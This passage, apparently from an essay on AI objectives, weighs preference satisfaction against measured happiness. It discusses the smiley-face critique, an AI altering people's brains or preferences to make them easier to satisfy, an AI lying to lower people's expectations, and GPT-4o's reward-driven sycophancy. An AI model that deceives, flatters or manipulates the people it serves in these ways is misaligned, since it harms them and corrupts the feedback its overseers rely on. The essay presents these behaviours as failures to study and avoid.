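Hospital patients remember pain in much the same way. Redelmeier et al. studied 154 people having a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible tube, and 133 having shock-wave treatment for kidney stones. Patients rated their pain during the procedure and later judged the total amount. Their judgments closely followed the worst pain and the pain in the last three minutes, but they did not remember long procedures as particularly bad. Kahneman and colleagues write that doctors and nurses who attended colonoscopies also ignored duration when judging a patient's overall discomfort, so an AI could not avoid the error by asking an observer.

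The hedonic term, U_h, would have to use feelings recorded at the time, which are much harder to collect than later reports. If designers instead asked people afterwards how bad something was, U_h would include the same errors of memory it was meant to correct.

Redelmeier et al. (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, then tested whether doctors could use the effect. They randomly assigned 682 patients to an ordinary colonoscopy or to one in which the doctor briefly left the tip of the instrument in place at the end, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. Patients who had the longer procedure rated the whole experience as less unpleasant (4.4 versus 4.9 on a ten-point scale). Over a median follow-up of 5.3 years, about half of all the patients returned for another colonoscopy, and the odds of returning were 41% higher after the longer procedure. The effect on memory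 was fairly small, and the effect on return visits was only just statistically significant.

An AI minimising pain during the examination would have removed the instrument at once. But a repeat colonoscopy can find cancer early, and a patient who cares about staying healthy might accept a few more minutes of discomfort if they made the next appointment easier to face. *Memories of colonoscopy* therefore shows that a misleading memory can serve a person's considered preferences better than an accurate one. Patients could agree to the extra discomfort beforehand, though telling them about it might weaken the effect.

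### Guessing how things will feel

People also choose by imagining how they would feel. The psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson call this *affective forecasting*, and argue that people usually overestimate how strongly and how long events will affect them. In a study they published with colleagues in 1998, assistant professors predicted how happy they would be in the five years after their tenure decision. On a seven-point scale, they expected to be at about 5.9 if they got tenure, a permanent post, and at about 3.4 if they didn't. Former assistant professors who had received the decision within the past five years reported about 5.2 if they had got tenure and about 4.7 if they hadn't, a gap of 0.5 points compared with the predicted 2.5.

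The study compared two groups of people, so it couldn't show that any particular professor had been wrong. But other research has also found that people underestimate how quickly they adapt to both good and bad outcomes. One explanation is that people imagining life without tenure think about losing the job and forget the friends, meals and weekends that would stay the same.

Psychologists disagree about how large the error is. In 2012, Linda Levine and her colleagues argued that the wording of the questions produces much of it. Researchers often ask people how they will feel if something happens, which people take to mean how they will feel *about* it, and later ask only how they feel in general. When Levine's team asked about the event both times, people predicted the intensity of their feelings accurately. Wilson and Gilbert replied that Levine's team had left out many studies that contradict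 their argument, and that the bias was real. Whichever side is right, forecasts carry some information. A 2012 meta-analysis by Mathieu and Gosling found that people who expected to feel better than others tended to do so, though the relationship was modest. Many studies have found that people exaggerate how strongly they will feel, but an AI shouldn't assume that people are generally hopeless at predicting their feelings.

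Suppose an assistant professor tells an AI that tenure matters more than anything and asks it to clear every evening for work. If she wants tenure because she thinks she would be miserable without it, the AI should tell her how people who are denied tenure usually feel a few years later. She may then want her evenings back, but if she wants tenure because she loves the work, this information won't change her plans. In both cases the AI needs better information about her feelings and reasons, but its objective doesn't need a separate term for happiness.

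### Better than expected

Feelings also depend on what people had expected. In *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014) had 26 people make 150 choices between a guaranteed amount of money and a gamble, and asked them after every two or three choices how happy they were right then. The players started with £20 and finished with £28.51 on average, but their happiness did not rise. It started at 60 out of 100 and ended at 54, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

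The researchers explained the ratings with this model:

Happiness(*t*) = *w*₀ + *w*₁ Σ γ^(*t*−*j*) CR_*j* + *w*₂ Σ γ^(*t*−*j*) EV_*j* + *w*₃ Σ γ^(*t*−*j*) RPE_*j*

The sums run over every choice *j* up to the current one, *t*. CR is the certain amount, if the player took it. If the player gambled instead, EV is the gamble's expected value and RPE, the *reward prediction error*, is what the gamble paid minus that value. *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ weight these three terms, and *w*₀ is the player's baseline mood. γ, which is between 0 and 1, makes older events count for less. It averaged 0.61, so a win five choices ago had about 8% (0.61⁵) of the effect of a win just now.

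The model accounted for about half the variation in each player's ratings. It also fitted the answers of 18,420 people who played a version on their phones. A preregistered replication, *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being* (2021), mostly confirmed the original results. The gambles are small and the ratings concern the present moment, so the model may not explain much about how happy people are with their lives.

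Even so, it gives some support to measuring feelings separately. The players presumably wanted more money, got it, and ended up no happier. Inferring their preferences more accurately wouldn't close the gap between what they wanted and how they felt, because there was nothing wrong with their preference. This doesn't settle whether an AI should trade some of the money for a better mood, and many players would surely say no.

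The model also shows how a badly designed hedonic term could go wrong. If a gamble has expected value *e* and pays *r*, its contribution to happiness just after the result is

*w*₂*e* + *w*₃(*r* − *e*) = *w*₃*r* − (*w*₃ − *w*₂)*e*

Rutledge and colleagues found in every experiment that *w*₃ was larger than *w*₂, so a person who had expected less feels better after the same result. Their example is an airline that has to announce a one-hour delay. If it first warns of a 50% chance of a six-hour delay, passengers expect to lose three hours, and the actual delay is two hours better than expected. With illustrative weights of *w*₂ = 1 and *w*₃ = 2, the expectation contributes −3 and the improvement on it contributes +4, for a total effect of +1. For passengers who had expected to leave on time, the total would be −2.

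An AI that maximised such a score could repeatedly lower people's expectations. It could tell a student that she would probably fail an exam she was likely to pass, or keep quiet about a friend's plan to visit. Rutledge and colleagues note that the benefit is limited because low expectations make people less happy while they wait. People also learn. Someone who kept getting better results than the AI had predicted would soon expect them unless the AI kept misleading her, and maximising the score gives it no reason to be honest.

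The size of a reward may affect happiness less than the model suggests. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, had 75 people bet repeatedly on one of two cars in a race. Participants had to learn each car's chance of winning from experience, but they were shown the prizes, which varied at random. They considered the prizes when choosing, but their happiness followed how surprising it was to win or lose, not how much more or less money they won than expected. An AI that maximised their happiness from moment to moment might therefore give them many small, unexpected wins instead of a few that they cared about.

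A term for the baseline *w*₀ would avoid some of this. *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms* treats the baseline as a person's set point for happiness and tests whether it is related to depression. Pleasant surprises would do little for the depressed woman if her set point stayed low, so a score based on the set point would give an AI a reason to offer her treatment instead. But the set point would be much harder to measure than a smile after a win.

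These results complicate the claim that dopamine has nothing to do with pleasure. According to *A link between age, affect, and predictions?*, Rutledge and colleagues later found that raising people's dopamine levels strengthened the effect of prediction errors on their happiness. But L-dopa, a drug that raises dopamine levels, doesn't seem to improve healthy people's mood on its own. Dopamine may affect how strongly people react emotionally to good or bad news without itself making them feel good.

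### Liking, wanting and approving

When a person's choices, memories and feelings differ, an AI could track them separately. Nandi (2018), in *Acknowledging Human Preference Types to Support Value Learning*, proposes learning three scores for each situation. *Liking* is the pleasure a person feels, which the AI would estimate from facial expressions, body language or questionnaires. *Wanting* is what moves the person to act, which the AI would infer from behaviour. *Approving* is what the person thinks they should do, which the AI would learn by asking people to rate how much they approve of each situation. Someone may like and want chocolate without approving of it, enjoy and approve of a hobby but rarely do it, or want a drug that they neither like nor approve of.

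These measurements are harder to separate than the definitions. A dieter who walks past a bakery may be resisting a strong craving because they approve of dieting, so behaviour reflects both craving and approval. A polite smile isn't good evidence of liking. But Nandi argues that several imperfect measures are safer than one, because when they disagree, an AI can treat that as a sign that it has made a mistake and ask the person.

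Nandi's main example is Bob, who is on a diet but has a sweet tooth.

| What happens | Liking | Wanting | Approving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob sees sugar and eats it | 5 | 20 | −10 |
| Bob sees sugar and resists | 0 | −20 | 5 |
| Bob never sees any sugar | 0 | 0 | 5 |

An AI that followed wanting would give Bob the sugar. So would one that added the three scores, since eating the sugar totals 15 and never seeing it totals 5. Nandi also tries a rule that picks the option whose scores have the smallest total squared distance from 100, and this too favours eating the sugar. A third rule uses the lowest of the three scores if it is below −5. Otherwise, it uses approval if that is negative, and the average of the three if not. Under this rule, eating the sugar gets −10, resisting it gets −20, and never seeing it gets about 1.7, so the AI would keep sugar out of Bob's sight.

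Never seeing the sugar is at least as good for Bob as resisting it on all three scores, so almost any sensible rule would rank it higher. The disagreement is over whether he should eat the sugar, and leaving out wanting, on the grounds that a craving has no value in itself, doesn't settle it. If liking and approving each run from 0 to 1, eating the sugar scores 1 for liking and 0 for approving, while both alternatives score 0 for liking and 1 for approving. With equal weights all three outcomes tie, so whether Bob gets the sugar depends on the weights the designers choose, just as it depends on q in Armstrong's sum.

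One reader of the proposal objected that the AI must still combine its scores for liking, wanting and approving in order to act, and that the right way to combine them may be very complicated and depend on distinctions that the three categories miss. Bob might be glad to eat cake at his daughter's wedding but not on an ordinary Tuesday, and no fixed weights on the three scores would capture that. Separate scores can still help the AI understand Bob, but they don't determine what it should do when they conflict.

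Nandi suggests choosing a rule case by case, for example by asking people how they want their own preferences combined. But their answers would be judgments about what should happen, so this method would in effect give approving priority over the other two. Another suggestion is to fit the rule to how satisfied people are in hindsight, but that would bring back the memory errors seen in the cold-water experiment.

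The reader also wondered whether an AI could learn from approval alone, since people wouldn't approve of anything bad. This would probably work for Bob, and it would also help many people with addictions. The students who chose the longer trial might well disapprove of their choice after seeing the readings. It is less likely to work for people who disapprove of their own happiness. Another reader pointed out that people who suffered emotional abuse as children often say they want to be happy, but hesitate or say no when asked whether they deserve it. If the depressed woman felt this way and had also stopped seeking company, her approval would match her behaviour, and of the three scores, only liking would give the AI a reason to think something was wrong.

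## What a powerful AI might do with each target

An AI that runs one household can do only limited damage by misreading its owner's mood. A far more powerful AI could consider many more ways to raise its score, including some that its designers never imagined and some that might help no one. Its mistakes would depend on whether it aims at happiness or at preferences.

### Teaching a machine to love smiles

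In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed guiding intelligent machines with emotions instead of laws, above all with unconditional love for all humans. Engineers would first build simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire this learned recognition into more complex machines as innate values, so that human happiness reinforced the machine's behaviour and unhappiness discouraged it. The machine would also learn to predict future happiness and use those predictions as values. In Armstrong's terms, the machine would have a q of 0.

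Yudkowsky criticised the idea in a draft book chapter in 2006. He asked whether a network trained on smiling people would also count a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. If so, a superintelligent machine with that network as its values might fill the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". He compared this to a story, retold in *Magical Categories*, which may not be true, about researchers working for the US Army who trained a network to spot camouflaged tanks. The network did perfectly even on photos it had never seen. But all the tanks had been photographed on cloudy days and the empty forests on sunny ones, so it had learned to recognise the weather.

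Hibbard (2006) replied on a mailing list that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and that such a recogniser would not mistake a molecular smiley for a happy person. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by assuming that the AI was clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a face.

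Yudkowsky (2006) answered that an AI could know the difference without caring about it. The AI doesn't review its own code and reject it if the programmers meant something else. "The AI *is* the code," he wrote. While the AI is weak, it can't make molecular smileys, so nobody corrects it for making them. By the time it can, it might understand that the programmers are horrified, but their frowns count for little against the vast number of objects that its objective scores as smiles.

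*Magical Categories* explains why more examples of the same kind wouldn't help. Suppose the training data contain three smiles, marked as good, and some frowns, cats, boats and cars, marked as bad. The AI could learn a rule that counts only the smiles of living people as good, or one that also counts molecular smileys. Both rules classify every training example correctly, because the data include no molecular smileys, so which one the AI learns depends on how it generalises. People reject the second rule because they know what they wanted the machine for, and the training data don't contain that knowledge.

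Hibbard was surely right that a capable AI could tell the two apart, but this would help only if its objective used that ability. In 2004 he had already revised his design so that the machine would keep relearning what happiness looks like, subject to the agreement of the people it recognised. People could then correct the rule after the AI had become more capable. Yudkowsky thought the same problem would recur with people's agreement, since the AI could mass-produce things that resembled programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about whatever was easiest to make.

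### Real happiness by the wrong means

A few days later another subscriber to the list, Robin Lee Powell, raised a different objection. Hibbard had by then added several conditions. The AI would recognise emotions as well as any human, weight unhappiness more heavily than happiness, and learn what makes each person happy in the long run. It would average happiness over people, so that it gained nothing by simply creating more of them. It would also score the dead as maximally unhappy, so that it had no reason to kill unhappy people. (This last condition has an ugly side effect. If death counts as the worst possible state, the AI has a reason to keep a dying man alive through any amount of agony.)

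Powell said that such an AI would find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard answered that it should aim at long-term life satisfaction rather than immediate pleasure. Powell thought a permanently switched-on pleasure centre was long-term satisfaction. Hibbard replied that most people wouldn't recognise this as satisfaction, since they consider people satisfied when they are active, love somebody, do meaningful work and have interesting conversations. Hibbard said the machine would learn to judge satisfaction the same way.

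Hibbard's answer is reasonable, but it keeps the AI away from the pleasure centres by adding something besides pleasure to its target. Love, work and conversation belong on an objective list of goods, and an AI that defers to what people recognise as a satisfying life defers to their judgments as well as their feelings.

Hibbard later found a fault that this answer did not fix. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he wrote that the AI would modify people to make it easier to give them long-term life satisfaction. For instance, if satisfaction requires meaningful work, the AI could alter people until they found sorting buttons meaningful. He withdrew the proposal, pointed to a newer one, and called the smiley-face argument moot. He never accepted that argument, and the error he admitted is closer to Powell's point.

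So there are two different failures. In the first, the AI mistakes a sign of pleasure for the feeling, as with the molecular smileys. Yudkowsky also pointed out that an AI with a perfect definition of a human smile could still fail this way, by wiring real people's faces into permanent smiles. A perfect measure of pleasure would prevent this failure, because it would detect no pleasure in the smileys and would measure what the people with wired faces actually felt.

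In the second failure, people really feel wonderful, but the AI got them there with surgery or drugs they would have refused. A perfect measure of pleasure would not prevent this, because the pleasure is real. Whether it counts as a failure depends on what is good for people. Harsanyi would object, as would anyone who would refuse to enter the experience machine. A strict hedonist could object only that another plan would produce more pleasure, or that the method might go wrong.

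Neither failure requires the AI to tamper with its own score, which is what writers on AI often mean by "wireheading". Tomasik (2014) argues, speculatively, that sophisticated AIs may avoid such tampering. An AI that judges each action by its current objective before acting would not rewrite its reward counter, because doing so makes nobody happier. But it could still operate on people's brains, because that would make them happier by its current objective.

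### Machines that predict pleasantness

Researchers have since built programs that do the first half of what Hibbard wanted. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced a collection of moral judgments called ETHICS. One part has about 23,000 pairs of short scenarios, which crowdworkers wrote and ranked by how pleasant each scenario would be for a typical American. For example, eating a sour apple ranks above eating a laundry detergent pod. Other workers ranked the pairs again, and the researchers threw out any pairs with substantial disagreement.

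A language model then learned a function U that gives each scenario a number. For a pair in which *s*₁ is the more pleasant, training reduces the loss

−log σ(U(*s*₁) − U(*s*₂)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

The loss is about 0.69 if the two scores are equal and about 0.05 if *s*₁ is 3 points higher. It depends only on the difference between the scores, so a function trained this way has no zero point between pleasant and unpleasant. Designers who wanted to set a limit on suffering would have to get that zero point from other data.

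The best model ranked 81.9% of ordinary test pairs correctly and 67.4% of a harder set, where guessing gets 50%. Hendrycks and colleagues also examined a slightly weaker model's scores, some of which were absurd. It gave 15.2 to winning $100,000, 14.9 to winning $101,000, and only 11.5 to winning $101,101. It also rated everyone on Earth dying higher than "I got into a severe car accident." A model can make such mistakes and still pass a test of ordinary comparisons, but an AI that maximised that model's scores would have a reason to let everyone die to prevent one crash.

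Later models did better on the same kind of test with less training. In *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024) took the numbers that an OpenAI model uses to represent a text and found the single direction along which the scenarios varied most. That direction alone ranked 73.9% of pairs correctly, nearly as many as an older model did after training on the whole dataset. They also report that GPT-4 reached 88% with careful prompting, in a test run by Rodionov, Goertzel and Goertzel (2023) for *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset*. Rodionov, Goertzel and Goertzel thought GPT-4's results suggested that learning common human values isn't the hard problem in AI ethics. *JETHICS* (2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 93.4% on a Japanese counterpart of the dataset.

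Mazeika, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *How Would The Viewer Feel?*, did something similar with 26,670 silent video clips averaging 14 seconds. Video sites use engagement to choose what to recommend, but people can find videos engaging that make them envious or angry, so the researchers wanted an alternative. Nine people compared each pair of clips, and the researchers kept only pairs on which at least eight agreed. The best model got 86.7% of pairs right, but put lists of three or four clips in the correct order only 44.6% of the time.

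All these tests leave out the comparisons people disagree about. They can show that a model correctly rates poison as worse than a sour apple, but not whether it can accurately predict how a particular man will feel after visiting his father.

Newer systems predict some human emotional ratings well and others poorly. Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, asked models to rate words and photographs that people had already rated. GPT-4o's average ratings often correlated with people's at 0.9 or more, out of a maximum of 1, although its ratings varied less between runs than people's did between individuals. Stories that unfold over time seem to be harder. *Brain-Aligned Multimodal LLMs for Social and Emotional Understanding of Cartoon Movies* (2026) reports that three models' ratings of how positive three animated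 films were had an average correlation of only 0.43 with people's. Models can also be consistently biased. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), they rated gains as more intense than equal losses, unlike people in the same kind of experiment. An AI with that bias might give too little weight to pain.

Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, gave six recent models survey profiles of 93,901 people in 66 countries and asked how satisfied each person was with life, from 1 to 10. The models correctly predicted that richer people would be more satisfied, but slightly exaggerated the difference. Their predictions varied too little within income groups, with a standard deviation of between 0.86 and 1.64 points, compared with 2.17 for people's real answers. The most relevant result for a hedonic term is that the models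 roughly identified which groups contained more very dissatisfied people, but often misjudged how many there were.

Simple statistical methods also compressed the answers, because a best guess for each person stays close to the average. Suppose ten people have identical profiles, and nine of them would answer 7 and the tenth 2. A model that predicts the average gives 6.5 for all ten. If the AI's designers have set a floor at 4, no prediction falls below it, so the one person the floor was meant to protect gets no help. To protect that person, the AI would need to observe people more closely or estimate the whole range of possible answers.

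### What behaviour can't reveal

An AI can't infer people's preferences from their behaviour alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). People act on their preferences, which might make preferences seem easier to observe than pleasure and pain, but people also make mistakes, and an AI has to work out which of their actions are mistakes.

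Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as two parts. A reward function R scores what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which includes the person's biases and errors, turns those wants into behaviour. The AI sees only the behaviour, π = p(R). They assume that it knows π completely, so it can predict what the person would do in any situation and would learn nothing by watching for longer. Even then, any reward function can be paired with some planner that produces exactly the same behaviour.

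Suppose the depressed woman turns down every visit. Here are four accounts of her that predict this equally well.

| What she wants | How she chooses | What the AI should do |
|---|---|---|
| To be alone | She picks what she wants most | Keep visitors away |
| Company | She picks what she wants least | Invite them |
| Nothing in particular | She says no out of habit | Nothing |
| Company | Usually well, but depression makes her expect visits to go badly | Help her test that expectation |

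Most people would find the last account more plausible than the second or third, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that an AI can't identify the right account by choosing the simplest. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an account. Any account must contain enough information to produce her behaviour, and a program that does this can be extended in a few lines to say that she wants whatever she does, that she wants the opposite, or that she wants nothing. So no account can be much shorter than these three. Reversing both what a person wants and how they choose also takes very little extra code, so a sensible account and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

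They also argue, without proving it, that a sensible account is longer than the silly ones, because it has to describe every bias and its strength. The fourth account of the woman would have to specify when and how much her depression distorts her expectations. The proof relies on a reasonable choice of programming language, because someone could always design one in which a favourite account takes a single character.

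Their example is a hand of poker. Alice has a very strong hand, and Bob can beat it only with two particular cards. He probably doesn't have them, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, meaning she matches his bet and they compare hands. If she wants money, she called because the odds favour her. But she might be in love with Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win, in which case she called because his confidence convinced her that he had the cards. These opposite aims lead to the same call.

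An AI could distinguish them by looking at how she decided. If her brain calculated the odds from the cards, she wants money, and if it judged Bob's manner, she wants Bob. This is one reason Armstrong's later plan looks for preferences in people's mental models. However, the AI would still need to know which processes in her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob. People routinely judge each other's motives and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, not learned from observation alone, about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake.

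One such assumption could be that a choice is probably a mistake if it keeps making someone miserable. It would favour the fourth account of the woman over the first, with her misery counting only as evidence of what she wants. But the AI also needs assumptions to infer her misery from her face, her words and perhaps her brain. For example, an AI told that people smile when they are unhappy could explain a smiling crowd as well as Hibbard's machine could.

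### Satisfying preferences by changing them

Even an AI that had learned someone's preferences correctly could satisfy them by changing them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) begins with Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant was trained to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than nagging. Alice ends up eating badly, feeling fine about it, and approving of what the assistant did, which would have appalled her when she first asked for help.

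In their mathematical model, a person's *cognitive state* θ includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. It can change from step to step, partly because of what the AI does, and each state has its own reward function R_θ. The designers then have to choose which state's reward function should judge each step. One obvious choice is the state the person is in at the time, so that the AI maximises

R_θ₀(step 0) + R_θ₁(step 1) + R_θ₂(step 2) + …

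Bob's case shows the problem with this. He doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, and he rates the first one the AI shows him at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. If leaving him alone is worth 0, the AI breaks even after two steps and is ahead after three, so its best plan over three or more steps is to convert him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible states and an irreversible change between them. If the changed person can be given a higher average reward than the original person ever could, an AI that plans far enough ahead will always make the change.

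This is very close to the error Hibbard admitted in 2012. His AI was meant to maximise satisfaction with life and this one maximises the satisfaction of preferences, but in both cases the result is judged by the person the AI has altered. Carroll, Russell and their colleagues think that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning already have roughly this objective, because they count clicks from users as they are at the time of each click.

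Scoring outcomes by the person's original preferences can also go wrong. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy, but he isn't doing anything about it. An AI that goes by his initial preferences would push him into writing poetry. Once he is a poet, he hates it and rates each further step at −10, but the AI keeps encouraging him because the earlier Derek would have wanted it to. Unlike Derek, the novelist who hates nearly every hour of writing still wants to write the book.

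Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing who does the scoring, and find faults in all of them.

| Who judges what the AI does | Main fault |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards the AI for making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection to being changed |
| The person at the start | Can freeze old preferences, or force someone into a life they come to hate |
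| The person they would have become without the AI | Prevents the AI from helping them improve on that, and can still lead to bad influence |
| The person at each moment, provided the AI doesn't alter how they change | Often leaves the AI with almost nothing to do |
| The person now, looking only one step ahead | Misses delayed harm, and makes the AI less capable |
| One version that designers pick as correct | Requires designers to pick, and may still lead the person away from that version |
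| Every version the person could become, with a veto for each | Often permits only inaction |

Planning over a shorter period isn't a general solution either. It would protect Bob, because converting him increases the system's reward only later. But a system that plans only one step ahead will show people clickbait even if that makes them trust the system less the next day.

Uncertainty about preferences, which Russell hoped would make machines defer to people, can make things worse if the AI handles it badly. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an AI that thinks a person's preferences after it has changed them might count as the person's real ones. Suppose it gives this a 2% chance. If it leaves a woman alone, her life scores 0.60 by her present preferences. If it gives her new preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, her life scores 1 by the new ones and 0.595 by the old. The expected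 score of changing her is

0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.595 = 0.603

which is slightly better than leaving her alone. The trick works only if the new life is nearly as good by her old preferences, but a powerful AI could search for preferences that meet this condition. And if she often makes mistakes, the AI has a simpler reason to interfere. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a robot serving human preferences as well as possible "would take control away from an irrational human", because it could pursue her aims better than she does.

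### Whether each term would catch the other's errors

An AI that scores both preferences and pleasure has some protection against the errors of each, though only under certain conditions.

| Error | Target that invites it | When the other term would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI produces signs of happiness that nobody feels | Happiness | When people would rather it didn't, which is nearly always |
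| The AI makes people happy by means they reject | Happiness | When it goes by the preferences they had beforehand |
| The AI mistakes a symptom or a habit for a preference | Preferences | When the mistake leaves the person unhappy |
| The AI changes people so that they are easier to satisfy | Preferences | When the changed person is unhappy |

The first row also needs a limit on U_h. If every molecular smiley added a point, enough of them would outweigh any loss of preference satisfaction, whatever weight below 1 the designers gave preferences. The third row covers the depressed woman but not Jayamma, the worker at the brick kiln, if she had become content with her position. In the last row, a hedonic term would give the AI a reason to let Derek stop writing poetry. It would not help Alice, who enjoys her fast food, and it could give the AI a reason to convert Bob to conspiracy theories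 if they cheered him up.

The two terms fail together when an AI changes someone into a person who is both delighted and satisfied. Suppose it can help the man who visits his father to go on with his life, which scores 0.9 for preferences and 0.6 for pleasure. Or it can alter his brain so that he sits at home in bliss and wants nothing else. By his present preferences, the second plan scores 0.05, and its pleasure score is 1. The AI alters him if

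0.05q + (1 − q) > 0.9q + 0.6(1 − q)

which holds only when q is below 0.32. So a preference term with enough weight protects him. But if the AI goes by the preferences he would have after the operation, the second plan scores 1 on both counts, and the AI alters him at every value of q. Adding a hedonic term to such a preference term, or the other way round, gives him no protection at all.

Designers could therefore insist that the AI always use the preferences people have before it acts. That would protect the man, but it would also count the depressed woman's present refusals against treating her, even if she would be glad of the treatment afterwards. In the model that Carroll and colleagues use, her treatment and the man's operation can look identical, because in both cases someone objects, the AI changes them, and they then approve. Carroll and colleagues point out that retelling Bob's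 story with different details but the same numbers can make the AI's influence seem desirable. Adding a hedonic term doesn't distinguish the two cases either, because both people end up feeling better. To treat her and leave him alone, the AI would need some account of which changes to a person are legitimate.

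## How present AI assistants weigh what users want against how they fare

An AI that alters people's brains to please them is still hypothetical, but hundreds of millions of people already use assistants that companies train partly on what users like. The companies haven't published a U_p and a U_h for these assistants, or a weight q between them. Outsiders can study only the signals that companies train on and the instructions they write for their models. This evidence shows what happens when a system learns from a crude measure of what people want, and how developers have responded, but it can't settle whether an objective needs a hedonic term.

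### What a rating records

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. A model that has already learned from a large body of text first imitates good answers written by people or by other models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, several *reward signals* score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's rules, and whether users like it. OpenAI chooses how much each signal counts.

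AI assistants often learn from human ratings through a *reward model*, a second program that learns to predict which of two answers a person will prefer. It is usually trained with the same loss that Hendrycks and colleagues used to rank scenarios by pleasantness, applied to answers instead. This loss would work just as well if raters said which answer would leave them happier in a month. But raters usually judge an answer right after reading it, so the reward model learns to predict their approval at that moment.

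Suppose the depressed woman asks an assistant to write a message cancelling dinner with her sister, and she gives the warm, tactful result a thumbs-up. Her rating contains no information about the evening she then spends alone, or about whether she would have liked the assistant to ask about it first. It also doesn't measure pleasure, since people can approve of an answer that upsets them, such as a correct warning about a lump.

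### OpenAI's flattering update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

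The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the company's early assessment was that the new signal and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI didn't publish the weights, but invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a user writes that his colleagues are all against him. One answer agrees with him, and scores 0.4 on the main signal and 0.9 on predicted thumbs. Another asks what happened, and scores 0.7 and 0.5. If thumbs have weight *w* and the main signal has the rest, the agreeable answer wins when

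0.4(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* > 0.7(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w*

which holds when *w* is above about 0.43. At a weight of 0.4 training favours the question, and at 0.45 it favours the flattery. A modest change in weights can therefore reverse which kind of answer the model learns to give, much as a small change in q could reverse the AI's plan for the depressed woman.

OpenAI's checks before release also relied heavily on user approval. The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to hold back future models over behavioural problems even when the user data look good.

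OpenAI's GPT‑4o update failed because many people's momentary approval was a poor guide to what they wanted from an assistant. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI pointed out that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that a single default couldn't suit all of them. That is true, but it doesn't explain the failure, because a separate default for each user, trained on that user's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, would have had the same fault.

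A hedonic term might not have helped. Because praise is pleasant, an AI scored on how users felt in the minute after each answer would also have been rewarded for flattering them, so the term would have needed to follow their feelings for weeks. The company didn't report how users felt during those few days or later, so the episode is evidence about the model's behaviour but not about its effects on users' happiness.

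The problem also appeared in 2026. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI updated GPT-6 on 29 October 2026 to give shorter answers with less flattery. The change applied to people on the free and cheapest plans, and to other subscribers once they reached their message limits.

### Why people rate flattery highly

One failed update can't show whether users in general reward flattery, but Myra Cheng and colleagues tested this in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). They first compared 11 leading models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often, even when users described deceiving or manipulating somebody.

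They then ran two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Those who got flattering answers were more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated these answers as better, trusted the model more, and were more willing to use it again.

People were randomly assigned to get one kind of answer or the other, so the flattery very probably caused the difference. It is less certain that it left people worse off, because the experiments measured intentions rather than how the quarrels turned out, and someone who refuses to apologise to a bullying brother may be doing the right thing. But the flattering answers moved people in the same direction whether or not they had been at fault, so they can't have been much use as advice.

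Most people who ask for advice about a quarrel presumably want to know if they have behaved badly. If so, the participants' idealised preferences would favour the franker model, and an AI that learned those preferences correctly would not need a score for pleasure to stop flattering them. But the ratings are the wrong evidence for learning those preferences, however many the AI collects. The flattery also changed the participants who gave the ratings, so the experiment is a mild but real case of an AI influencing the preferences by which it is judged.

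### Heavy use and loneliness

Companies also watch how much people use a product. If use were a good sign that an assistant was improving people's lives, it could correct some of the errors in users' ratings.

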